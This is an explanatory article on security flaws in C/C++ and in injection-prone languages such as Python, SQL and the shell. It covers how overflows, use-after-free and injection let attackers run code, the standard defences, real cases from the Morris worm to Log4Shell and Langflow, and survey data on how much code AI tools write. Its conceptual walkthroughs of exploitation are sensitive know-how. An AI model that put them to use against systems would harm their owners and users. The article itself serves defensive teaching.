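# Security risks of memory-unsafe and injection-prone languages in code written with AI assistance

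## Programming languages, security flaws and AI coding tools

A few programming languages account for most of the world's software, and several make dangerous mistakes easy. In C and C++, which are used to write most operating systems and web browsers, a program can read or write outside the memory it is meant to use. In Python, JavaScript, PHP, SQL and the command shell, a program can take text from an outsider and run it as code. Either mistake can let an outsider take control of the machine. Programmers still make both mistakes, although they have known about them for decades.

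Since the early 2020s, AI tools have written a growing share of new code. They were trained on code that people wrote, including its mistakes. Many now work inside large existing codebases (all the source code of a product or organisation), which also contain old mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether these tools repeat familiar flaws, add to them or help remove them.

### Vulnerabilities and the two catalogues

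A vulnerability is a bug that someone can use to make a program do something its owner did not mean to allow. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A program that prints dates in the wrong format annoys its users, but nobody gains from it. A bug is a vulnerability when an outsider can trigger it, usually by sending unexpected input, and gain something, such as access to other customers' records.

The most serious result is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. That code has the same permissions as the attacked program, so if a web server can read the customer database, the attacker can too.

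Two public catalogues cover software security flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities, each identified by a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read a server's memory. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw. Heartbleed is an example of CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, and CWE-89 is SQL injection. A flaw gets a CVE number only if someone finds it in released software and reports it. Mistakes that developers catch before release never get one, and flaws in companies' private web applications rarely do, so the CVE list is a poor guide to how often people or AI tools write insecure code.

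Researchers test a coding tool by giving it a set of tasks and sorting the resulting flaws by CWE class. The choice of classes matters because a headline rate of "vulnerable" code will often mix flaws that the language makes more likely with flaws that have little to do with it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a study from ETH Zurich, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written web services for seven classes. Three of them involve data running as code: SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, in which one person's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. But the seven also included badly protected passwords and faulty permission checks, which a programmer can produce in any language.

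### Memory-unsafe and injection-prone languages

A running program stores each piece of data in a reserved area of memory. A memory-unsafe language, such as C or C++, does not stop the program from reading or writing outside that area. Two very common errors are the buffer overflow, which is a write past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and the use-after-free, which is the use of memory after the program has released it for reuse. Such an error may have no visible effect, crash the program, or change values that control what the program does next. Attackers try to cause the last of these. Memory-safe languages prevent such accesses. Java checks every array access while the program runs, and Rust's compiler rejects most of the dangerous code before it can run, except in blocks that the programmer has marked "unsafe".

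Injection is a flaw, unrelated to memory safety, in which a program treats input meant as data as code or as a command. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting the name from a web form into a database query. The database receives a single string, with nothing to separate the programmer's text from the visitor's, so a visitor who knows the query language can change what the query does. A language is injection-prone if its ordinary features make this flaw easy to introduce, either because programs in it commonly build commands by joining strings or because it offers dynamic evaluation, which runs text as code while the program is running. The `eval` function does this in Python, JavaScript and PHP.

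Memory safety and injection risk are independent. Python and JavaScript are memory-safe but injection-prone. Even Rust offers no general protection against a badly built database query, so Sun and colleagues ran the same kinds of injection test against web services in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. A C program can manage memory correctly and still pass untrusted input to the command shell.

Real systems usually contain both memory-safety and injection risks. The standard Python and PHP interpreters are written in C, and a web service in either language will typically call C or C++ libraries to decompress files or decode images. An uploaded image may pass through a script that builds a database query and then through a C library that copies the image into memory.

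### Three ways AI writes code

Here, a coding assistant means any AI tool that writes code for a developer. Nearly all of them use a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text and code that produces new text piece by piece. The model draws on what it learned in training and on its context, the text that the tool supplies along with the request. The three kinds of assistant differ mainly in how existing code gets into that context.

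The oldest kind of AI coding tool completes code as the developer types. It proposes the rest of a line or a whole function, which the developer accepts or ignores. It uses the code around the cursor as context, often with snippets from other open files. Some newer versions suggest the next edit instead of the next words, and Sun and colleagues note that their context can include the developer's recent edits.

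In basic chat use, the model generates code from only the developer's description and whatever else the developer pastes in. The prompt may contain nothing about the project the code will join, such as whether another part of the program has already checked the input. Many security studies have tested models this way, with a written task and no surrounding project, which is a rare situation for a developer in an established company.

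A coding agent works in the repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history. It searches the files, opens those that look relevant, edits some of them, compiles the project, runs the tests and reads the error messages, then tries again if something failed. The output of every step goes into the model's context, so an agent can find and use the project's own safe function for database queries, which a model in a chat without access to the repository could not do. It can also find an unsafe example and copy that. The agent chooses which files to read, and in a codebase of millions of lines it will read only a small part.

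These types of tool overlap, since many chat windows inside code editors can now open files and run commands. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence, because a flaw rate measured on completions in 2021 and one measured on agents in 2026 come from different models and from tools that had access to very different amounts of the project.

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025.

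Sun and colleagues cite this number as the share of Google's code that *agents* generated, but Pichai's term was the wider "AI-generated", which could include completions that an engineer accepted, and he described the move to agents as still under way at Google. The figure also covers only one company, which has unusual resources. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured. By October, Pichai had said that the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

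Outside Google, the figures come from surveys, including several large ones by JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools. JetBrains (2026) found that nine in ten developers were regular users of some AI tool in their jobs in January 2026, and 74% had adopted specialised coding tools rather than only general chatbots. Its larger annual survey, run from May to July, covered more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of them used coding agents at work daily and 90% at least weekly. Anthropic's agent Claude Code was the most widely used, at 39% of developers. GitHub Copilot, which began as a completion tool and was the subject of much of the early security research, had fallen from 29% to 21% in a year.

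Using an agent every day is not the same as letting it write everything. The same survey asked what share of the previous month's work code fell into each of three categories, and JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives these averages:

| How the code came about | Average share reported |
|---|---|
| Fully generated by agents | about 47% |
| Written by the developer with some AI assistance | about 38% |
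| Written by the developer without AI | about 27% |

The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges such as "21%–40%" and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaled to total 100%, they would be roughly 42%, 34% and 24%. They are based on respondents' impressions of their own work, not counts of lines. JetBrains set regional quotas and reweighted the answers, partly to avoid over-representing its own customers. Answers varied widely. About 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code, and one in five wrote no code without AI.

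An earlier survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, produced a figure of similar magnitude. According to EconoTimes, the 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Sonar's question combines generated and assisted code, which JetBrains separates, so the two results do not form a trend. It seems safe to conclude that by mid-2026 AI contributed to well over half of professional developers' new code, and that agents alone wrote nearly half.

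In the survey, developers who work mainly in JavaScript, TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript) or Go reported that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code, the highest shares. Java and Python developers reported 48% to 51%. C and C++ developers used agents least and still wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand. If those reports are roughly right, agents so far write a larger share of the code in injection-prone languages than in memory-unsafe ones. However, the survey groups developers by their main language, and a Python developer may well write some C.

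These volumes matter because AI can amplify flaws, meaning it can add more of them to a codebase than people would have added, either by writing worse code line for line or by producing more code. If a team's AI tools cut its flaws per thousand lines by a third but double the number of lines it produces, the team adds a third more flaws than before. A tool can also inherit flaws, reproducing kinds of mistake already present in its training data or in the surrounding code, without raising the total.

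### Four ways to test code for flaws

Studies of AI-written code report very different flaw rates, partly because they do not all count the same thing. Four methods recur. They can be compared using a C function that copies a customer's name into a 64-character buffer without checking the name's length.

Static analysis means searching source code for flaws without running it. A static analyser would probably flag the copying instruction, since it matches a pattern that the tool's makers consider dangerous. A "flaw found" this way is a warning, and this one would be a false alarm if every other part of the program already cut names down to 30 characters. Analysers also miss flaws that their rules do not cover, and two of them can give quite different totals for the same code.

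A sanitizer is a compiler addition that stops a running program when it makes a memory or arithmetic error. Any error it reports actually happened on that particular input. But a sanitizer will miss an overflow that occurs only with names longer than 64 characters, for example, if no test supplies one. Testers therefore often combine sanitizers with fuzzing, the automatic generation of huge numbers of unusual inputs. Memory sanitizers don't help with injection, because a database query containing an attacker's commands can run without a memory error.

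Formal checking turns the program and a rule, such as "never write past the end", into logical conditions, and a tool called a solver searches for input values that break the rule. Bounded model checking, a common form, covers only runs up to a set length, such as those in which each loop repeats at most ten times. When the solver finds a flaw, it produces specific values that cause the error, here a name of 65 characters or more, which is much stronger evidence than a warning. But the rest of the program may never pass the function such a name, so studies that check short pieces of code in isolation will tend to find high rates of flaws. A clean result is also stronger evidence than under the other methods, because it rules out every violation of the stated rule within the bound.

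The fourth method is to run a known attack against the finished program. For web services, Sun and colleagues sent prewritten hostile requests and looked for effects such as leaked records. For C and C++ projects, they rebuilt the software with the AI's code and ran an input known to trigger the original vulnerability. A successful attack demonstrates that the code has a flaw, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, because a different attack might have worked. Sun and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how secure the code is. They count only implementations that are both correct and secure, since a web service that did nothing would resist every attack. In the web tasks, "correct" meant passing tests of the service's functions, but in the C and C++ tasks it meant only that the project still compiled.

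## How unchecked strings and memory in C and C++ let an attacker run code

Dennis Ritchie devised C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s for writing the Unix operating system, work that began on a tiny machine with meagre programming tools (Ritchie, 1993, *The Development of the C Language*). C leaves the programmer to do several jobs that later languages do automatically, such as checking lengths and releasing memory. C++ grew out of C and added safer strings and arrays, but it kept the old ones, which many programs still use.

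### Strings and arrays with no stored length

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes, and a byte's number is its address. C stores a string as characters in consecutive bytes, followed by a byte with the value zero, called the terminator, so "Ada" takes four bytes. C does not record the string's length, so a program finds it by counting from the first character until it reaches a zero byte. If the terminator is missing, the program keeps counting through whatever data comes next.

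Arrays have no stored length either. To find item *i*, a C program multiplies *i* by the size of one item, adds the result to the array's starting address, and reads or writes there. It does not check that the array has that many items.

The function that declares the array can find its size, but a function that receives the array as an argument gets only a pointer, the address of the first item. InformIT's *Secure Coding in C and C++* shows how easily programmers forget this, with an example function meant to clear an array of 12 numbers. The function uses `sizeof`, C's operator for measuring sizes, to work out how many numbers there are. But `sizeof` measures the pointer there, so on a typical 64-bit machine the function clears two numbers and leaves the other ten unchanged. The standard function `strlen` doesn't help, because it counts the characters in a string, not the space in the array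 that holds it.

### Why copying functions overflow

The function `strcpy(destination, source)` copies bytes from the source address to the destination address until it has copied the string's terminator. It takes no argument for the destination's size, so it writes past the end of the destination when the source string is too long.

`sprintf`, which builds text from a template, has the same gap. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University gives an example in its secure C coding rule *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data*. A program adds ".txt" to a name from outside the program and stores the result in a 128-byte array. Any name longer than 123 characters overflows the array, because ".txt" takes four bytes and the terminator takes one.

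`gets` is more dangerous than `strcpy` and `sprintf`, which are harmless if earlier code has made sure that the text fits. `gets` reads a line of input into an array, and the programmer cannot check the line's length first because the text has not arrived when the call begins. The C standards committee removed `gets` from the 2011 version of the language but kept the other two functions.

Safer replacements, such as `strncpy`, `snprintf` and the functions in Microsoft's `strsafe.h`, take a size as an extra argument. They can't verify that size, and programmers make common mistakes with it. A call such as `strncpy(dest, src, strlen(src))` passes the length of the source instead of the room in the destination, so the limit grows with the input and doesn't prevent an overflow. Programmers also pass the size of the whole buffer when appending text to one that is already half full. On Windows,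 where many strings use two bytes per character, passing a size in bytes to a function that expects a count of characters can double the limit.

`strncpy` also writes no terminator if the text reaches the length limit, and the next function to read the string runs past its end. SEI's *STR03-C* suggests that checking tools look after every `strncpy` call for a line that adds the terminator. `snprintf` does add one, but it cuts long text short, and a shortened file name may refer to a different file.

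### A 20-byte input in a 16-byte buffer

Suppose a shop's program keeps a record for each customer, with 16 bytes for the surname followed directly by a four-byte credit limit. The program copies the surname into the record with `strcpy`. The surname Bartholomew-Jameson has 19 characters, so it takes 20 bytes with its terminator.

| Bytes of the record | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
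| 1–16 (surname) | empty | "Bartholomew-Jame" |
| 17–20 (credit limit) | 100 | "son" and the terminator, which the program reads as 7,237,491 |

The letters s, o and n have the character codes 115, 111 and 110. Most computers store the lowest part of a number first, so the four bytes give a new limit of 115 + 111 × 256 + 110 × 65,536. The program does not crash or report an error, and it prints the surname correctly because the terminator is still at the end of the text. This customer changed the limit by accident, but someone who understood the layout could set it deliberately by choosing the last letters.

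### From overwritten data to control of the program

The effect of an overflow depends on what is stored next to the buffer. While a function runs, its local variables, including small arrays, are usually stored in a region of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the function's return address, which is the location of the instruction the program should run after the function finishes. On most machines, a local array is stored at a lower address than the return address and a copy fills memory towards higher addresses, so a long enough overflow overwrites the return address. When the function finishes, the processor continues from whatever address is now stored there, so an attacker who supplied the overflowing bytes can control what the program does next.

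An attacker can also redirect a program by overwriting a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of a function to call later, for example when a download finishes. When the program makes the call, it jumps to the address the attacker wrote. Function pointers can be stored on the heap, the region where a program allocates blocks of memory with `malloc` and releases them with `free`. A heap overflow can therefore give an attacker control even though no return address is nearby.

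The first famous case was the Morris worm, a program that began copying itself across the Internet on the evening of November 2, 1988. It reached thousands of computers and overloaded many of them with copies of itself. It spread partly through `fingerd`, a service that gave out information about a machine's users. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explains that `fingerd` read each request with `gets`. The worm sent a request longer than the buffer, which overwrote the return address and made `fingerd` run instructions contained in the request. This worked only on VAX computers. The same request crashed the service on Sun machines because the worm's author had not prepared a version for their memory layout.

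The worm also spread without memory errors, by guessing passwords and by using a debugging option in the mail program `sendmail` that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Programmers at Berkeley published patches for the software flaws by about 9 p.m. on November 3. Spafford pointed out that experienced C programmers already knew the problems with `gets` and similar functions but kept using them, and he predicted that new flaws would appear as memories of the worm faded.

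More than 37 years later, the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system descended from Berkeley's Unix, fixed a very similar mistake. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was in a module that checks signatures on requests to a file server. According to the official advisory, FreeBSD (2026), the module copied part of each network packet into a stack buffer without checking that it would fit. markj (2026), who wrote the fix, noted in *rpcsec_gss* that this part could be up to 400 bytes long, much more than the buffer could hold. The fix adds one length check.

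The flaw was severe because the module runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the whole machine. The two documents differ on who could have taken over a machine. FreeBSD says that an authenticated user could run code in the kernel, and that the overflow itself needs no authentication. markj wrote that an unauthenticated user could both trigger the overflow and run code. The flaw affected every supported version of FreeBSD, but only kernels that had loaded the module were vulnerable. The project fixed all supported versions on March 26, 2026. A researcher at Anthropic had found the flaw using Claude, the company's AI model.

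### Allocation sizes that wrap around

A program can also overflow a buffer by requesting too little memory in the first place. This line requests room for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int *items = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the machine stores sizes in 32 bits, the largest possible size is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. C's unsigned arithmetic drops anything that doesn't fit, so a larger result wraps around to a small number, like a car's mileage counter after its last nine. Let *n* be 2³⁰ + 1:

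4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4.

The program needs more than four billion bytes but requests only four, which `malloc` successfully allocates. A loop that then stores *n* numbers writes the first inside the block and the rest past its end. The loop looks correct to a reader because it stops at *n*.

The guard has to come before the multiplication and must not overflow itself, so it divides:

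```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) {
    return NULL;   /* too many items: refuse */
}
```

`SIZE_MAX` is the largest possible size, and here the division gives 2³⁰ − 1, so the program rejects any *n* above that. SEI recommends this test for some of Mozilla's drawing code, which multiplied the number of points by the size of a point without checking. The 2023 version of C adds `ckd_mul`, which multiplies and reports whether the result fitted. Programs can also use `calloc`, which takes the number of items and their size separately and multiplies them itself. Some early versions did not check for wrapping, but SEI expects modern ones to.

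Programmers can easily miss a case. A reader of SEI's rules pointed out that a counter in one of SEI's model solutions could wrap after an enormous input. David Svoboda, who replied for SEI, called the danger largely theoretical but rewrote the example.

On a 64-bit machine, `sizeof` normally produces a 64-bit number, so the multiplication also uses 64 bits. The same line then passes the full 4,294,967,300 to `malloc`, which either allocates that many bytes or reports failure. The calculation would wrap only if *n* were at least 2⁶², far more elements than any real computer can hold in memory. A tool that checks the line must therefore assume a particular machine type, and a warning based on 32-bit sizes may not apply to a 64-bit server.

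The larger size helps only if the programmer uses it throughout. In OpenSSL, a text-conversion function calculated its output size in an ordinary `int`, which has 32 bits even on most 64-bit machines. In the worst case described in the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-7383 (OpenSSL, 2026), 2³⁰ characters of four bytes each made the size wrap to zero, so the function requested one byte and wrote several gigabytes past it. OpenSSL rated the flaw "Low". None of its own network or certificate code could trigger the overflow, and an application would have to pass the function at least half a gigabyte of an attacker's text.

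The same advisory describes a flaw that affects only 64-bit Unix-like systems. OpenSSL truncated the length value of any data item larger than two gigabytes, which could make it read past the end of a buffer. The flaw is limited to those systems probably because C's `long` type has 64 bits there and can hold a length that does not fit in an `int`, whereas on Windows `long` has only 32 bits.

### Use-after-free and format strings

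C programs must release heap memory by passing its address to `free`. The pointer still holds the old address afterwards, and nothing stops the program from using it again, even though `malloc` may have since given the same bytes to another part of the program. If those bytes once held a function pointer and now hold text from a network message, the program may treat the text as an address and jump to it.

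These errors are hard to see in code because the release and the later use may be far apart. The most serious flaw in OpenSSL's June 2026 advisory, CVE-2026-45447, was of this type. While checking the signature on a certain kind of malformed message, OpenSSL could release an object that belonged to the calling application, which would later use the object or release it again. The library and the application could each look correct when read separately, because the mistake lay in which of them was responsible for the object. The OpenSSL project warned of crashes and possibly remote code execution, and issued fixes for every affected version, although only customers with premium support could get them for the two oldest.

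Format-string flaws involve C's printing functions. `printf` takes a template, in which markers that start with a percent sign stand for values, and the values themselves as further arguments. It cannot check how many arguments it received. If a programmer writes `printf(message)` to print text from a visitor, any markers in that text become part of the template. `printf` then fetches values that nobody supplied and reveals whatever is in memory. One marker writes a number to memory, which can give an attacker control. Writing `printf("%s", message)` instead prevents this by treating the visitor's text purely as data. Modern compilers can warn about the dangerous form.

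### Canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation

Because C code still contains such errors, compilers and operating systems try to make them harder to exploit. One defense is the stack canary, a value, usually random, that code added by the compiler places between a function's local arrays and its return address. Just before the function returns, the program checks the canary and stops if it has changed. This catches an overflow that runs straight through to the return address, although the attacker can still crash the program. It does not protect the heap, and it would not have protected the credit limit, which sits next to the surname in the same record. An attacker who can read the canary through another flaw can also write the correct value back.

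With non-executable memory, the operating system marks the stack, the heap and other data areas so that the processor will not run instructions stored there. This would have stopped the Morris worm's `fingerd` attack, which sent its instructions as data. Attackers responded by redirecting programs to instructions already in the program or its libraries, which must remain executable for the program to work.

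Such an attacker needs to know where the existing instructions are. Address randomisation loads the program, its libraries, the stack and the heap at different addresses each time, so a guessed address will probably crash the program. This protection weakens considerably if the program has a second flaw that exposes memory contents, as Heartbleed did, because one leaked address can reveal the position of a whole library. 32-bit machines also have fewer possible positions, so an attacker may be able to try them all against a service that restarts after every crash.

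Together these defences often force an attacker to find two flaws instead of one, and make the effect of an overflow hard to predict. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed CVE-2025-15467, an unchecked copy into a fixed-size stack buffer while reading encrypted messages. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*, says that whether the flaw allows remote code execution "depends on platform and toolchain mitigations". OpenSSL still rated it "High", partly because the copy happened before any check of the sender's keys. The older versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 were unaffected, so the mistake did not come only from OpenSSL's oldest code.

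### Bounds checks, ownership and "unsafe" blocks

In February 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI called buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because effective ways to prevent them are well known. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* recommends canaries and testing with sanitizers, but notes that memory-safe languages can prevent every type of memory-safety flaw, while other measures may address only some.

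The simplest protection is the bounds check. Languages such as Java and Rust keep each array's length with the array and check every position against that length before reading or writing. An attempt to put 20 bytes into a 16-byte array causes an error that stops the program, or at least the operation, before anything is written outside the array. An attacker may still be able to use such errors to crash the program. The checks take a little time, though compilers remove many that they can prove unnecessary. In C++, the standard `vector` array checks the position if the programmer writes `v.at(i)`, but generally not with the more common `v[i]`.

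Bounds checks also limit the damage when a size calculation overflows. Rust's ordinary integer arithmetic can wrap around in release builds, but if that makes a buffer too small, the first write past its end fails the check.

Use-after-free needs a different solution. Java, Go and Python release memory automatically once nothing in the program refers to it, which requires extra work while the program runs. Rust's compiler instead enforces rules of ownership before the program ever runs. Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust releases the value when its owner goes out of use. Passing a value to a function normally hands over ownership, after which the compiler rejects any use of the old variable:

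```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
drop(name);              // releases the string
println!("{}", name);    // the compiler rejects this line
```

A function can also borrow a value, receiving a reference to it without becoming its owner. The compiler ensures that no reference outlives its value and that a function does not release a value it has only borrowed. The OpenSSL error with the application's object would break that rule. Rust also prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part holds an ordinary reference to it. Otherwise, a growing list might move to a larger block of memory and leave the reference pointing at the old one.

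Some necessary code cannot satisfy these rules, such as code that controls hardware directly or calls a C library. Rust lets the programmer put it in an `unsafe` block, which permits a few extra operations. The most important are following a raw pointer, which is an address without any guarantees, and calling functions whose safety the compiler cannot check, including most of those written in C. Rust's other rules still apply inside the block, and ordinary array accesses still have bounds checks. But the programmer must make sure the extra operations are correct. A mistake can corrupt memory that safe code elsewhere relies on, so the crash may occur far from the block that caused it. Reviewers can at least search for the word `unsafe` and start there, whereas in C almost any line might be responsible.

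CISA warns developers not to override a safe language's guarantees in this way. It also notes that writing part of a product in such a language does not fix memory-unsafe code in the libraries the product uses.

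## How dynamic evaluation and text-built commands let an attacker run code

Rewriting a web service in Java or Python removes buffer overflows from its own code, but not injection flaws. These typically arise when the service joins its own code and an outsider's text into one string and passes it to an interpreter, a program that runs text as instructions. Python, the command shell and databases all run text this way.

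An interpreter first parses the string by splitting it into names, numbers, quoted text and punctuation and working out which instructions they form. If the outsider's text contains a character that ends a quotation or starts a new instruction, the interpreter treats that character as if the programmer had typed it. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* reports that the two agencies described the database version of this mistake as "the co-mingling of database queries and user-supplied data" and blamed developers' inattention. The article also quotes an explanation that attributes the flaw to SQL itself, which "makes no real distinction between the control and data planes".

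Memory safety does not prevent injection attacks, because every read and write stays within bounds. The usual defences for C programs don't help either. Non-executable memory has no effect, because the processor runs only the interpreter's instructions, and the interpreter processes the attacker's text like any other script. Address randomisation hides locations the attacker doesn't need to know. Injection attacks therefore tend to be more dependable than memory attacks, and the same text will often work on every server with the same software version. Three of the most serious flaws of recent years, Log4Shell, the React Server Components flaw and the Langflow flaw, were all in software written in memory-safe languages.

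What an attacker gains first depends on which interpreter receives the text.

| What the program builds or loads | What interprets it | Usual first result |
|---|---|---|
| Code for `eval` or `exec` | The program's own language | Remote code execution |
| A shell command | The command shell | Remote code execution |
| A database query | The database | Stolen or altered data |
| A template for a page or message | The template engine | Leaked secrets or remote code execution, depending on the engine |
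| Saved objects | The language's object loader | Often remote code execution, in formats such as Python's pickle |

### Running text with `eval` and `exec`

Python's `eval` computes the value of an expression given as a string. `exec` runs whole statements, including ones that load libraries. A programmer might use `eval` to let visitors type a formula into a price calculator. But the string can contain any Python expression, so a visitor could also read files or start other programs with the calculator's permissions.

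A narrower tool can usually replace `eval`. Python's `ast.literal_eval` accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists, and a calculator needs only a small parser that recognises numbers and arithmetic signs. Programmers sometimes try to make `eval` safe by hiding dangerous functions from it. In Python this generally fails, because code can still reach those functions through ordinary objects.

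Langflow is an open-source Python application for building AI agents by connecting components on a screen. Some components contain Python code, and one of its web addresses was meant to check that code. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) explains that every version before 1.3.0 ran any code sent to that address, without requiring a login or using a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what code can reach. NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the flaw as both code injection and missing authentication.

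The security company Horizon3.ai reported the flaw in February 2025, and Langflow's developers released a fix in late March. A researcher published working attack code on April 9. Within days, decoy servers run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recorded scans for the flaw, some of which tried to fetch a file of passwords. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5. In June the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025) warned that attackers were using it to install Flodrix, malware that uses infected servers to flood other sites with traffic.

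There were few possible targets. Help Net Security cites a count of about 470 Langflow servers reachable from the internet in early May, down from more than 500 a month earlier. It was unclear how many of them had the fix.

That fix put the address behind a login but left other routes to `exec`. In March 2026 the CVE Program's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) described a second route. Langflow let visitors without an account run workflows that owners had made public. The address for running these workflows also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor, and Langflow passed any Python code in it to `exec`. CISA listed this flaw as exploited five days after the record appeared.

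### Shell commands built from strings

A web service often runs another program, for instance to shrink an uploaded photo. Many languages let a programmer write the command as they would type it, insert the file name and send the result to the shell. C does this with `system` and Python with `os.system`. But spaces, semicolons, dollar signs and several other characters have special meanings in the shell. A space in a photo's name can split the name in two and make the command fail. A semicolon ends one command and starts another, so a visitor who controls the file name can add a command. Since the shell's main purpose is to start programs, this too leads directly to remote code execution.

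The safer method does not involve the shell:

```python
subprocess.run(["resize", filename, "small.jpg"])
```

On Unix-like systems, Python gives this list to the operating system, which starts `resize` and passes it each item as a separate argument. A semicolon in the file name is then treated as part of the name. A file name that begins with a hyphen is still a risk, because many programs treat such an argument as an option. Programmers can avoid this by generating the file names themselves.

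Nadeau writes in *CISA and FBI warn the public about OS command injection vulnerabilities* that the two agencies issued an alert about these flaws in July 2024. The flaws kept appearing in new products, although manufacturers had well-defined ways to prevent them.

### A database query in two versions

Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's balance, and `name` holds the text from a web form. The programmer can write the query in two ways:

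```python
# Joined strings
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# A parameter
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

For a customer called Jameson, both lines give the same result. For one called O'Brien, the first line sends this text to the database:

```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

In SQL, apostrophes mark the beginning and end of a piece of text. The database therefore takes the "O" in "O'Brien" as the whole name and "Brien" as the next part of the query, and reports an error. This customer broke the query by accident, but an attacker could put valid SQL after the apostrophe, such as a condition that matches every account.

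In the second version, a question mark stands in for the name. The database parses the query before it has the name, so the query can only search the `accounts` table, compare each name with one value and return the balance. The program then supplies that value separately, and the database uses it only in the comparison and never parses it as SQL. If a visitor entered a complete SQL command, the database would look for a customer with that name and find nobody. Because the database treats any text this way, the programmer does not need to know which characters are dangerous.

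Other languages work similarly. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives a Java example in which `prepareStatement` receives the query and `setString` supplies the name.

Safe and unsafe versions of a query can look almost identical. *Parameterize Database Queries*, OpenStack's guide for developers of its cloud software, includes among its incorrect examples one that inserts a value with Python's `%` operator. Some Python database libraries also use `%s` to mark a parameter. With these libraries, the same query text can be used both ways: `execute(query % name)` inserts the value into the query string, while `execute(query, (name,))` passes it as a parameter.

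Some libraries only imitate parameters. With its default settings for MySQL, PHP's PDO library escapes the values (marks their special characters as ordinary text) and then inserts them into the query itself. This is much safer than leaving each programmer to escape values, but it works only if the library escapes them correctly.

Parameters can replace only values, because the database needs the names of tables and columns when it first parses the query. GitHub therefore warns that developers have to protect some parts of a query by other means. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, for example, the program should compare their choice with a list of permitted columns. Text already in the database also needs parameters, because a program may store a customer's name safely and later paste it into a different query.

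SQL injection usually exposes data first, because databases are built to read and change data. OpenStack's list of possible results includes stolen passwords, altered or deleted records, and the ability to run commands on the database server. Whether an attacker can run those commands depends on the database's features and on the permissions of the account the website uses.

Theft of data alone can do great damage. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal files from users of MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer product. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate by the security company Emsisoft that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

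### Templates and Log4Shell

A template engine fills in the blanks in a web page or an email. The template `Hello {{ name }}` becomes "Hello Ada" when the program supplies "Ada" as the name. In many engines, such as Jinja for Python, the braces can also contain calculations and function calls.

A flaw arises when the programmer pastes a visitor's text into the template instead of supplying it as a value, a mistake much like writing `printf(message)` in C. The server-side engine then evaluates any expression in the text. Some engines can only look up values the program has supplied, although these may include passwords. Others give access to enough of the underlying language for an attacker to run any code. Many engines escape values automatically to prevent cross-site scripting, but this does not help once the visitor's text is part of the template.

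Log4Shell, CVE-2021-44228, was a flaw of this type in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. Log4j looked up values for certain expressions in log messages and replaced the expressions with them. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a contribution in July 2013 that let those expressions use JNDI, Java's interface to directory services. A JNDI lookup could load code from another machine, and Log4j did not prevent lookups on an attacker's machine. Anyone who could get the right text into a log could therefore run code on the server, and servers log a lot of text from strangers, including user names and browser descriptions.

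Log4j lets programmers write a fixed message and supply the values separately, much as in a parameterised query. *Apache Log4j CVEs*, published by the library's maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation, states that an attacker who controlled only those values could still run code. This was possible because Log4j searched for expressions after inserting the values, when they and the fixed text were already one string.

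An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. It became public on December 9, a day before Apache released a fix. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was recording 400 attempted attacks per second.

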